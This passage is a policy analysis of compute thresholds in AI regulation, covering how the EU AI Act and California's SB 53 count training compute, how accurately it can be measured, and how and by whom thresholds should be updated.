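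**Distillation** raises the question of whether a student model's compute total should include any of its teacher's compute. Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to train the teacher but include the compute used to produce its outputs, because the outputs are tailored to the student. This is true if the teacher comments on the student's own attempts. But if the teacher labels a fixed collection of texts, the labels don't depend on the student, and another developer could reuse them. The study's test would then exclude the compute used to produce the labels, but its table of examples includes distillation without making this distinction.

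Lawyers have described the rule for distilled models differently from the Commission's own text. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) treats a distilled model as carrying its parent model's compute, so that a small version is still general-purpose if the larger one was. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines lets developers leave out the compute used to train the parent. For a distilled model trained with 10^24 FLOP and a parent trained with 10^26, the two readings give compute totals that differ about a hundredfold. The confusion is understandable, because the guidelines elsewhere treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model.

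**Synthetic data** is where Erben and colleagues depart most openly from the Act. They acknowledge that Recital 111 lists it, but would leave out reusable data for several reasons:

- A regulator can't easily tell synthetic text from human text in a dataset, or work out which model wrote it.
- The compute behind each sample depends on how many others the developer rejected.
- A dataset may come from many models. UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers, used 17, and many of their developers keep their compute secret.
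- A company that generates its own data shouldn't have a higher total than one that buys the same data from a supplier.

These are good reasons to think the count will be inaccurate, but they don't show that the computation is irrelevant to capability. The European Commission compromises by counting the computation used to generate private synthetic data and exempting public data. This is easier to apply, but two identical models can have different totals if only one developer published its dataset. It also doesn't help a company that buys private data, because the company may not know how much computation the supplier used.

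**Merged models** produce a much larger disagreement. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts for each token. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, because they expect such a model to draw mainly on abilities that its parts already have. That gives 10^25 FLOP, which does not exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. The European Commission would count the compute used to train all ten, which comes to 10^26 FLOP.

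The industry's guidance is closer to the Commission's approach on this point. *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI developers, treats models that a developer combines and then trains further as one model and counts all the resulting computation toward it. Models that work together but are never trained together, such as a chatbot and a separate safety filter, count separately.

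Failed experiments cause less dispute, because the Frontier Model Forum, the Commission and Erben and colleagues would all leave them out of the count. But deciding what has failed can be difficult. If a developer abandons a branch of training but uses text that the branch generated, it has gained more from the branch than knowledge of what didn't work, and the Commission's exemption no longer clearly applies.

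### Measuring what counts

Once a developer knows what to count, it can estimate the total with 6ND or from its hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

According to Erben and colleagues, utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips achieve) is typically 20–60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish.

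For 23 models with enough published information to use both methods, estimates from the 6ND formula and the hardware method differed by an average factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The formula leaves out some operations, such as those that compare every token in a long text with the others. For Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed calculation that includes them gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which differs from the simple estimate by about 6%. The hardware method counts everything the chips did, including work that the law may exempt, but it can't separate techniques that shared a chip. It also misses a teacher model that ran on another company's machines.

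Assuming the wrong number format can cause larger errors. Chips typically perform twice as many operations per second when each number takes up half as many bits, so an estimate can be off by a factor of two. The Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues agree that every operation should count equally, whatever its format.

Yet Erben and colleagues depart from that principle for BitNet, an experimental design that stores each parameter in very few bits and replaces most multiplications with additions. They suggest that 6ND could shrink to as little as 0.16ND because the simpler operations use about 38 times less energy, but using less energy doesn't reduce the number of operations. A run of 10^26 FLOP under 6ND would count as 2.7 × 10^24 under the reduced formula, well below the EU's threshold. California's law counts integer as well as floating-point operations, which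 leaves less room for argument about unusual formats.

To combine the two estimates, Erben and colleagues propose the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the estimates are a and 1.4a, it is:

√(a × 1.4a) ≈ 1.18a

The geometric mean is a factor of 1.18 from each estimate, so it is proportionally as close to one as to the other. An ordinary average is proportionally closer to the higher estimate. For example, estimates of 0.5 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 are each a factor of two from the 10^26 threshold. Their ordinary average is 1.25 × 10^26, while their geometric mean is exactly 10^26.

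The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, apparently by mistake. The difference is tiny, but it can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. For example, estimates of 0.85 × 10^26 and 1.19 × 10^26 have a geometric mean of 1.006 × 10^26, just above a 10^26 threshold, and a harmonic mean of 0.992 × 10^26, just below it.

Either mean helps only if the estimates are independent and their errors are random. Developers often calculate utilisation from the tokens processed, assuming 6N operations for each. Over a whole run, that gives:

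utilisation = 6ND / (chips × peak speed × time)

Putting this into the hardware formula gives 6ND again, so the developer still has only one estimate. If 6ND is too low because someone forgot a stage of training, averaging it with a correct hardware estimate gives a less accurate answer than the hardware estimate alone. Comparing the two is more useful than averaging them for finding both honest mistakes and false reports.

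The proposed 20% cut-off for minor techniques is also based on the 1.18 figure, which Erben and colleagues rounded up. They reason that anything smaller is lost in measurement noise, but leaving techniques out always lowers the estimate, whereas noise can also raise it. The Frontier Model Forum is stricter and accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. A 20% allowance does make sense for some techniques, because they use too little compute to need a detailed record. In one example from Erben and colleagues, training the language model Tülu 405B on pairs of better and worse answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of its total.

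### How much the errors matter

The European Commission lets developers estimate compute with any one method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must give that figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, which is far more precise than a 30% margin of error justifies.

With a 30% margin, a developer can be sure which side of a 10^25 threshold it is on only if its estimate is above 1.43 × 10^25 (10^25 / 0.7) or below 0.77 × 10^25 (10^25 / 1.3). For a 10^26 threshold, the uncertain range is 0.77 to 1.43 × 10^26, which includes all three totals in the worked example.

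Erben and colleagues aren't very worried about errors of this size, because thresholds usually differ by a factor of ten. In their example, a run of 2 × 10^25 is overestimated as 4 × 10^25, but both figures are above the EU's threshold and below the American one. The gap between thresholds doesn't help a developer at 0.9 × 10^26, though, because the same overestimate would put it above the American threshold.

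But few developers should be in that position for long. If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^27, about 13% would fall within the uncertain range around 10^26. A developer whose training compute grew fourfold each year would pass through the range in just over five months. It could treat itself as covered in the meantime, which is manageable when the duties are mainly publishing and reporting.

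Disagreements about what to count are the more serious problem. In the worked example they change the total by a factor of 1.6, which is more than the average gap between the two methods of measurement, and for merged models they can change it tenfold. A regulator can resolve these disagreements by publishing a rule on what counts, but better measurement can't. The Commission's guidelines are therefore clearer than the text of either law, even where their choices are debatable.

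### When a developer knows

Developers also have to know their total compute early enough to report it on time. The EU's AI Act requires them to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that they will. The Commission expects developers to estimate their cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins, since they have to reserve the chips by then. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring their compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. A company that continues to train a model after release could therefore cross the threshold when the model already has users.

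Erben and colleagues give three different answers in the same study on when a developer "knows". In their summary, they say that developers would typically be certain enough one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. They also recommend that developers make a first notification when they settle their allocation of compute, typically three to four weeks before training. In a table of development stages, they place the commitment of resources, which they consider the best trigger for notification, a few days to two weeks before training starts.

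The choice affects what a regulator can do with the notice. If a developer knows four weeks ahead, its two-week notification deadline falls two weeks before training starts, and the regulator has time to ask about security. If it knows only three days ahead, the deadline falls 11 days after training starts. Erben and colleagues inferred these timelines from limited public information because AI companies rarely describe how they plan their runs.

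Aequirement could also be triggered before training starts, when companies plan their infrastructure (3 to 12 months ahead) or design the model (1 to 3 months ahead), but the compute estimate is still very uncertain at those stages. Waiting until training ends would give an exact figure, but that would come two to six months after the start, too late for any precaution during the run.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder for developers to know early whether they will be covered. The developer in the worked example knows from the start that pre-training will take 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP, but it may not decide how much reinforcement learning to do until it sees how the model performs. SB 53 covers a developer that has started training and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power. If two companies did identical work, the one that planned its reinforcement learning in advance would be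 covered months before the one that decided later. A regulator would have to look at internal plans to tell them apart, and a change in the counting rule during training could invalidate even a careful plan.

A developer that contests its model's classification in the EU must still meet its duties while the European Commission considers its arguments. It can't use its safeguards to contest the classification, because the Commission regards a model with high-impact capabilities and good safeguards as a model with systemic risk that the developer is managing.

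### Modified models

Companies often start from a model that someone else trained. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a company that modified it would count as a provider if it used more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same new data takes proportionally more computation. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

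If the original model is in the Act's top tier, a company that crosses the one-third threshold also takes on the top-tier duties, including notification. The company has to document only its modification, so it doesn't have to reconstruct how someone else trained the original.

If the company doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is in the top tier, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it isn't. For example, if a top-tier model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 10^26 FLOP on its modification before it becomes the provider, while one that has to use the fallback can use only about a thirtieth of that. The fallback gives a definite limit, but whether a company has to use it depends on how much the original developer discloses.

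The one-third rule can also leave a model above the EU's threshold with nobody responsible for the top-tier duties. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The second company isn't a provider because it used only 31% of the original amount, and the first company's total remains below the threshold. The Commission calls the rule only indicative and could still designate the model individually, but a company reading the guidelines in good faith would conclude that it had nothing to report. Erben and colleagues would require notification once it is reasonably certain that the combined compute will exceed the threshold.

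SB 53 seems to have a similar gap. Its total includes the original run and later modifications, but its definition of a developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". If one company trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and another adds 0.2 × 10^26, the model passes 10^26 although neither company has used that much. On the most natural reading, neither is a frontier developer. The same wording also means that the thousands of people who fine-tune downloaded models do not have to work out whether the law applies to them.

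## How should the threshold change over time?

A compute threshold set in law stays the same while training methods improve, chips get cheaper and people learn to cope with what older models can do. Better methods are a reason to lower the threshold, because a dangerous model takes less compute to train than it used to. Erben and colleagues give two reasons to raise it. First, a model that was once risky may stop being risky as society adapts, for instance when defenders use newer models to fix the flaws an older one could exploit. Second, regulators have limited staff to examine models. Cheaper compute adds to that problem, because each year more developers can afford a training run of any given size.

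Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues ask whether the EU wants to find the newest models so it can learn what is coming, or to cover every model with a given level of capability. These two aims require very different thresholds.

### One threshold, two corrections

Suppose a law starts with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability to a third each year. To keep covering the same capability after two years, the threshold has to fall:

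10^26 / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose also that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year. If the law is meant to cover only the frontier, the threshold has to rise:

10^26 × 4² = 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP

The two answers differ by a factor of (3 × 4)², or 144. After a third year the factor would be 1,728.

Threefold was a common estimate of the yearly efficiency gain until recently. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three figures close to it, including a guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a statistical model in which capability rises by 0.168 units whenever training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and by another 0.297 units a year even if compute stays the same. A year of better methods is therefore worth as much as multiplying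 compute by:

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

Other versions of the analysis give estimates from no gain to a 50-fold gain. For models that used the best methods of their time, the central estimate is ninefold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures algorithmic progress more directly. For each level of capability, it identifies the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and measures how fast the minimum falls. The median rate is 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average is about 60-fold. This is close to what a regulator needs to know, because a threshold that holds capability constant has to cover whichever developer reaches that capability with the least compute. But each rate depends on only a few models, so one unusual model can change it a lot.

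In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviews the published estimates and estimates that AI models become about ten times more efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. Ho's figure includes post-training, which the published estimates don't fully capture. Ho acknowledges being unsure of the figure and points out that it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, although the two models were released less than six years apart and don't look that different.

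For the growth of the largest runs, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about fivefold a year. With tenfold and fivefold in place of threefold and fourfold, the two corrections become:

10^26 / 10² = 10^24 FLOP

10^26 × 5² = 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP

The gap is now 2,500-fold. The table shows how much the gap depends on the two rates. Every threshold starts at 10^26 and moves for two years.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth of largest runs per year | Threshold for constant capability | Threshold for the frontier only | Gap |
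|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 144-fold |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2,500-fold |
| 2-fold | 5-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 100-fold |
| 50-fold | 5-fold | 4 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 62,500-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.6-fold | 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^26 | 676-fold |
| 10-fold | None | 10^24 | 10^26 | 100-fold |

The table includes the last two rows because fivefold growth is a long-run trend and may not describe the present. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year before November 2026. The largest training runs can grow faster than that only temporarily, by taking a larger share of the chips. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's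 threefold, though that money also pays for experiments and for serving customers.

Even if the largest training runs don't grow, the thresholds that serve the two aims will differ by a factor of 100 after two years. Better data on training runs would narrow the range for the frontier threshold, but it wouldn't close the gap between the two thresholds.

Lowering the threshold to hold capability constant also becomes impractical quite soon. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, which a small start-up or a well-funded university lab could afford, and a run of 4 × 10^22 FLOP costs about $28,000. A threshold that low would cover a huge number of developers and exempt almost none, so it would no longer work as a first filter.

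Adaptation could make such a low threshold unnecessary if the law is meant to limit harm. But if better methods let the same amount of compute do ten times as much each year, 10^26 would remain the right number only if defences improved enough each year to offset that gain. That may happen for some risks, such as cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, because vaccines and protective equipment don't improve as fast as software.

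### What the laws are aiming at

The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever those models improve. The European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, says the threshold should be updated so that it continues to single out the most advanced models.

The American state laws are harder to interpret. They call the covered models "frontier" models, which suggests raising the threshold as the frontier moves. But they define catastrophic risk by fixed amounts of harm. Judged by that definition, the threshold should already have fallen. The 10^26 figure dates from the federal executive order of October 2023, and three years of threefold annual gains would bring its equivalent down to about 3.7 × 10^24.

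Arnold and Bernardo suggest that legislators write a purpose clause to control later updates. One of their examples would limit coverage to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. This would stop an agency from using a law on extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots. But the agency could still move the threshold in either direction, citing the first criterion to justify 2.5 × 10^27 or the second to justify 10^24. To guide updates, the clause must use only one criterion, or the law must set a separate threshold for each.

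### How many models are covered

There is no reliable public count of the models above 10^25 or 10^26, because most developers don't publish their compute. Crowell & Moring's "handful" is the best available estimate for 10^26. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months.

Earlier forecasts were too uncertain to be much use for planning. In 2025, Erben and colleagues projected how many models would have passed 10^25 by August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across the three dates, their confidence intervals ran from 25 models to 2,007. The unit that evaluates models for the EU had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which is one or two people per model if there are 25 models, but about 56 models per person if there are 2,007.

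Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 because they think the present one covers too many older models that probably don't pose systemic risks. They want it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to be reviewed twice a year. If it covered 15, the regulator would have more than two members of staff for each. When a dangerous ability spreads to smaller models, they would rather respond with other rules and lower the threshold only as a last resort, since lowering it would also bring in many old models.

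Erben and colleagues based their advice partly on compute growing faster than efficiency, though they warned that the measurements were very uncertain. If that is true, the most capable models are usually also the largest, and a rising threshold drops only models that are well behind. The estimates from 2026 suggest that efficiency is instead growing faster, perhaps tenfold a year, while the compute used in training runs grows fivefold at most. Erben and colleagues anticipated that their approach could fail in this way, or because developers might stop training larger base models and improve existing ones through post-training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of the second problem in 2025, but OpenAI's o1 and o3 look like an early case, since they predict text about as well as GPT-4o and are far more capable.

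Anthropic's disclosure makes the recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP look even riskier. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that, the change could end the presumption of systemic risk for some of the most capable models on the market. The Commission could still designate those models individually, but it would have to identify them first. Europe is under pressure to adopt the higher American threshold, while Anthropic is recommending the EU's current one in the United States.

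Old models are a problem for a low threshold, but a law could exempt them instead of raising the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model once it has fallen out of use, or once it has been on the market for months without materially contributing to the risk in question. A law could then keep a threshold of 10^25 for new models and exempt Llama 3.1 405B. The regulator would still have to oversee every new model above 10^25, so exemptions would reduce its workload less than a higher threshold would.

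The Commission has discussed the threshold for more than a year without changing it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that it would brief member states in September 2025 on its plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Lobbyists had asked for 10^26 in *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, because they thought a threshold of 10^25 covered less capable models than the Act was meant to cover. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

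### Who can change the number

A law can give someone the power to change the threshold, or it can contain a formula that changes it automatically.

| Method | Speed | Legal limits | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act (EU) | At least several months | Has to reflect the state of the art; Parliament or Council can block it | The Commission never decides |
| Agency rulemaking (US) | Often a year or more | Agency needs authority from a statute; courts can overturn the rule | Politics or litigation stops the rule |
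| Scheduled review with recommendations (California) | A year or more after the recommendation | Only the legislature can act | The legislature ignores the advice |
| Link to the largest known run | Immediate once the figure is official | Statute has to define whose figure counts | Companies influence the figure; efficient models escape |
| Effective compute | Immediate once the efficiency factor is official | The factor has to survive legal challenge | A wrong factor covers the wrong models |

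The European Commission says the compute threshold is one of the few parts of the AI Act that it can amend without a new law. To do so, it consults experts from the member states, then drafts and adopts a delegated act. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

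This timing fits badly with two reviews a year. If a review takes two months and the objection period lasts three, the new threshold takes effect about a month before the next review begins. If Parliament extends the objection period, the next review begins before the new threshold takes effect.

Article 51(3), in the text on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and better hardware is usually a reason to raise it, so the examples don't show which way it should move. The Commission could probably justify an increase by arguing that the frontier has moved, but since neither example concerns staffing, it would find it harder to justify one by arguing that its evaluators are overworked.

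The words "when necessary" also let the Commission put off changing the threshold. The Act requires it to review the list of high-risk uses every year, but Article 51 sets no schedule for reviewing the compute threshold. The Commission's power to act quickly has made little difference so far because it doesn't have to use it.

In the United States, a legislature can let an agency set the threshold. A federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, responds to the important ones and issues a final rule, which companies can challenge in court. President Biden's executive order told the Commerce Department to replace its interim thresholds with technical conditions of its own and to keep updating them. The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, eleven months after the order, but it had not finished the rule, and the interim threshold of 10^26 was still in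 force, when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

An executive order is a weak basis for such a rule because the next president can revoke it. A statute would be stronger, but legislators hesitate to hand over the power to agencies. Arnold and Bernardo identify three worries: sudden changes that upset companies' plans, agencies that extend a law beyond its purpose, and agencies that don't know enough to do the job. They recommend a fixed schedule for reviews, a list of the evidence the agency must consider, public comment, a clause stating the law's purpose, and enough staff to make urgent changes between reviews.

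California left the power to change its threshold with the legislature. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must assess the law's definitions and recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Any change then needs a bill, which both houses must pass and the governor must sign. Most California statutes take effect on the following 1 January, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would normally change the threshold in January 2028 at the earliest. If training methods become ten times more efficient in that year, a threshold that was right when the department recommended it will be ten times too high when it becomes law.

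The legislature could allow for this by enacting the number it expects to need later. Erben and colleagues propose something similar in Europe. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year and the review period is six months, the regulator should allow for a doubling. They also want the regulator to publish a non-binding range for future thresholds, because training runs take two to six months and a developer needs to know which rules will apply when its run ends.

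California has another reason to hesitate before changing its threshold, because it now shares its definition with New York and Illinois. If California alone changes the number, developers will have to check their models against different thresholds in different states.

### Formulas that change it automatically

A formula could set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, an example Erben and colleagues give. If the largest known run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. When someone completed a run of 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 without a vote or a consultation.

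Every model between 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 would then no longer be covered by the law because of another company's actions. A developer with several models in that range would benefit from announcing one enormous run, even if the resulting model was poor. Erben and colleagues warn about such strategic disclosure, and suggest that a trend across many frontier models would be more robust than a single record. However, a regulator can only calculate a trend if developers report their compute.

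Neither version accounts for better methods. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so GPT-4.5 would still have set the threshold after OpenAI had a better model. If developers keep making large gains with training runs of the same size, a linked threshold won't change, and increasingly capable models will fall below it.

Effective compute is an attempt to correct for this. It converts a model's training compute into the amount that would have produced the same capability with the methods of a base year:

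effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since the base year

The law can then keep its number. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 in 2024 terms, and a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Whether the law covers the model depends on the official estimate of progress:

| Assumed efficiency gain per year | Effective compute in 2024 terms | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 × 10^25 | No |
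| 3-fold | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 10-fold | 2 × 10^27 | Yes |
| 50-fold | 5 × 10^28 | Yes |

All four rates are within Ho's 80% interval. Across them, the effective compute of the same model varies by a factor of 625, far more than it does from any disagreement about what counts as training. A company just above the threshold would have good grounds to contest the estimate in court.

More research would narrow the range, but a single factor may not exist. The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that it doesn't. An earlier study had estimated that ten years of progress made training 22,000 times more efficient, or about 2.7-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny run by current standards, the gain could be only 20-fold. Most of the difference comes from the switch from the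 LSTM, an older design, to the transformer. Ho reports that the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16.

Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators could measure efficiency themselves through ablation studies, which compare models trained with and without a particular improvement. They note that such studies are prohibitively expensive at the scale of frontier models. Small experiments are affordable, but if gains grow with scale, these experiments will understate the compute saved at 10^26 FLOP. Even the experiments on the transformer stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers had to extrapolate to 10^23.

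Some developers also have better methods than others. Ho admits that one of his papers assumed every lab had equally good methods at any given time, and that the economist Parker Whitfill showed the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated. A common factor would overstate the effective compute of a developer with old methods and understate that of one with the best methods. Giving each developer its own factor would fix that, but the regulator would have to test each developer's models to calculate it. The regulator could then use the test results instead of compute.

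The factor also has to match the law's rule for counting compute. Ho thinks much of the measured progress comes from better training data, including text generated by other models. Most estimates of training compute leave out the compute used to generate that text, so models trained on it look more efficient than they are. The EU counts that compute if the developer generated the data privately. Multiplying the EU's total by Ho's tenfold rate would therefore count part of the improvement twice.

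A law can account for better training methods without a formula that fixes their rate of improvement. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 did this by covering models likely to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. But this shifted the difficulty to developers, who would have had to predict a model's performance before training it.

### Lessons from computer exports

Over many years, the US government repeatedly revised the performance threshold in its export controls on supercomputers. Officials measured performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second.

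In late 1997, Congress required exporters to notify the government before they sold computers above 2,000 MTOPS to a group of countries that included China, Russia and India. The president could raise the limit, but had to report to Congress and then wait 180 days. In January 2002, President George W. Bush announced a limit of 190,000 MTOPS, a 95-fold increase in about four years, or roughly threefold a year. At that pace, the appropriate limit grew by a factor of about 1.7 during each 180-day wait, so every new limit was out of date when it took effect. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

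This process worked fairly well for updating the limit. Presidents of both parties used their power to change it, and it kept moving. That compares well with the EU's record so far, and it suggests that a compute threshold can keep up with the frontier if an executive has the authority to change it and companies are pressing for a change. But nearly all the pressure was for higher limits, because computer makers wanted to sell their products. Companies will likewise support raising an AI threshold, while few besides Anthropic will support lowering one.

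The limits failed because they measured the performance of individual computers, and buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters wherever the limit was set. Regular revisions may even have helped keep the metric in use until 2006, because officials could respond to each complaint by raising the limit.

The power to update the threshold should therefore include changing the metric. Article 51(3) partly allows this, because it also lets the Commission supplement the Act's benchmarks and indicators. Reviewers would need to examine models below the threshold as well as above it. In the 1990s, the warning sign was that powerful systems built from unrestricted parts were appearing outside the controls. The equivalent sign today is the number of leading models below 10^26, which a review would miss if it counted only the models above it.

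## What happens when the criteria conflict?

A regulator that finds capable models below its threshold can cover models based on their expected performance, count more kinds of computation, update the threshold more often, or tie it to the largest known training run. Each change improves the threshold on one criterion and makes it worse on another, most often clarity.

### Following risk or drawing a clear line

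California's legislators tried both sides of this trade-off within a few months. The May 2024 draft of SB 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, covered a model if it was trained with enough computing power that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers would have judged performance by the benchmarks commonly used for leading models.

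This clause would have kept up with better training methods, and developers could have applied it before training because it depended on expected performance rather than a test of the finished model. But honest developers could have reached different answers, because the draft didn't name the benchmarks and a model may match another at mathematics but do worse at general knowledge. At the end of December 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos still knew of no model that had passed 10^26 operations, so developers would have been comparing their models with one that apparently didn't exist. Each would have had to extrapolate from its own private scaling curves, which a regulator couldn't easily check.

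The final version replaced the clause with a plain number, 10^26 operations, plus a compute cost above $100 million. The cost requirement made the number less plain than it looked. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a run had to be larger than that before the bill covered it:

10^26 × (100 / 70) ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

If the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the real threshold would have risen to 2.9 × 10^26 after one doubling and 5.7 × 10^26 after two. The price assumed here is optimistic, so the cost requirement might have started to matter somewhat later. Either way, the threshold would have risen while better methods made smaller runs more capable, which is the opposite of what the May clause would have done.

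The bill fixed the threshold only until January 2027, when a state agency would have begun updating it. Developers would have had two years of certainty, and officials would then have been responsible for keeping the threshold accurate. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that the debate was about whether to regulate by cost and number of computations or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He objected to relying on cost and compute, the kind of measures that had allowed the legislature to make the bill's definition clearer.

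### Closing gaps or telling developers what counts

Broad wording makes a threshold harder to avoid because it covers workarounds that nobody has thought of yet. Under the EU's Recital 111, compute used for a training technique invented next year will count automatically if the technique is meant to improve the model before deployment. SB 53 lists particular stages, so a court might have to decide whether the same compute counts. But the EU's broad wording is also less clear, and developers had to wait for the Commission's guidelines to find out how the recital applied to failed experiments, teacher models and purchased data.

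SB 1047 also had a catch-all, "covered model derivative", which included copies of a covered model with post-training changes other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. This kept developers from escaping the bill by modifying a covered model or building it into other software. Taken literally, though, the category included nearly every product built on a covered model, since a product almost always combines the model with other software. The bill limited the confusion by placing its main duties on the company that trained the model, or on one that fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million, so a small company making an app didn't have to work out what counted as a derivative.

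Tax authorities have faced this conflict for much longer. Britain has detailed tax rules and, since 2013, a general anti-abuse rule, which lets the authorities cancel the tax benefit of an arrangement that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. That test is so hard to meet that ordinary taxpayers can ignore the rule. A compute law could similarly count toward the threshold any computation that a developer had moved outside the definition mainly to stay below it. This would cover a company that set up an affiliate to generate its training data, but not one that adopted more efficient training methods, because a developer always has a good commercial reason to use less compute.

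### Changing the number during a training run

Suppose a developer starts a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in January, when the threshold is 10^26. The regulator lowers the threshold to 10^25 in March, and the developer releases the model in July.

If the threshold on the release date applies, a reduction during training can bring under the law a developer that had good reason to think itself exempt. That developer can't retroactively protect the weights for the months it has already spent training. If the threshold on the starting date applies, the model stays exempt for as long as people use it, and anyone who hears that a reduction is coming has a reason to start training early. A company that keeps updating one model for years could claim the old threshold for each update.

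Six months' notice of a new threshold would protect nearly all developers from a change in the middle of a training run, since Erben and colleagues put the length of a run at two to six months. But the delay would make the threshold track risk less closely. If methods become ten times more efficient each year, they improve by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, in six months, so a threshold that was right when announced would be about three times too high when it took effect. Erben and colleagues propose setting the number ahead of time, but that helps only if the regulator can forecast the rate of improvement, which nobody knows well.

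The law can avoid much of this conflict by treating duties separately. Rules about security during training can apply only to runs that start after the threshold changes, while a duty to evaluate models before release can apply to every model released after the change. Raising the threshold requires no notice, because it only removes duties.

### Letting the frontier set the number

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run adjusts automatically, but someone has to establish how large that run is. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* gives about 10^27 FLOP for leading models, which would put the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A regulator that accepted only figures backed by published evidence might have to use an older model such as Llama 3.1 405B, which would put the threshold at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 26 times lower.

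The company with the largest training run knows the run's true size, and its biggest model is above the threshold whether or not it discloses that figure. It can therefore decide whether to disclose based on how the threshold affects other models. Announcing the run would raise the threshold, so a company with no smaller models to exempt can stay quiet and keep its smaller rivals covered. Those rivals have the most to lose from a wrong figure but cannot correct it.

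Requiring confidential reports would help, as would setting the threshold once a year between a fixed minimum and maximum. But each safeguard makes the formula more like an ordinary number that officials revise.

### Rules and standards

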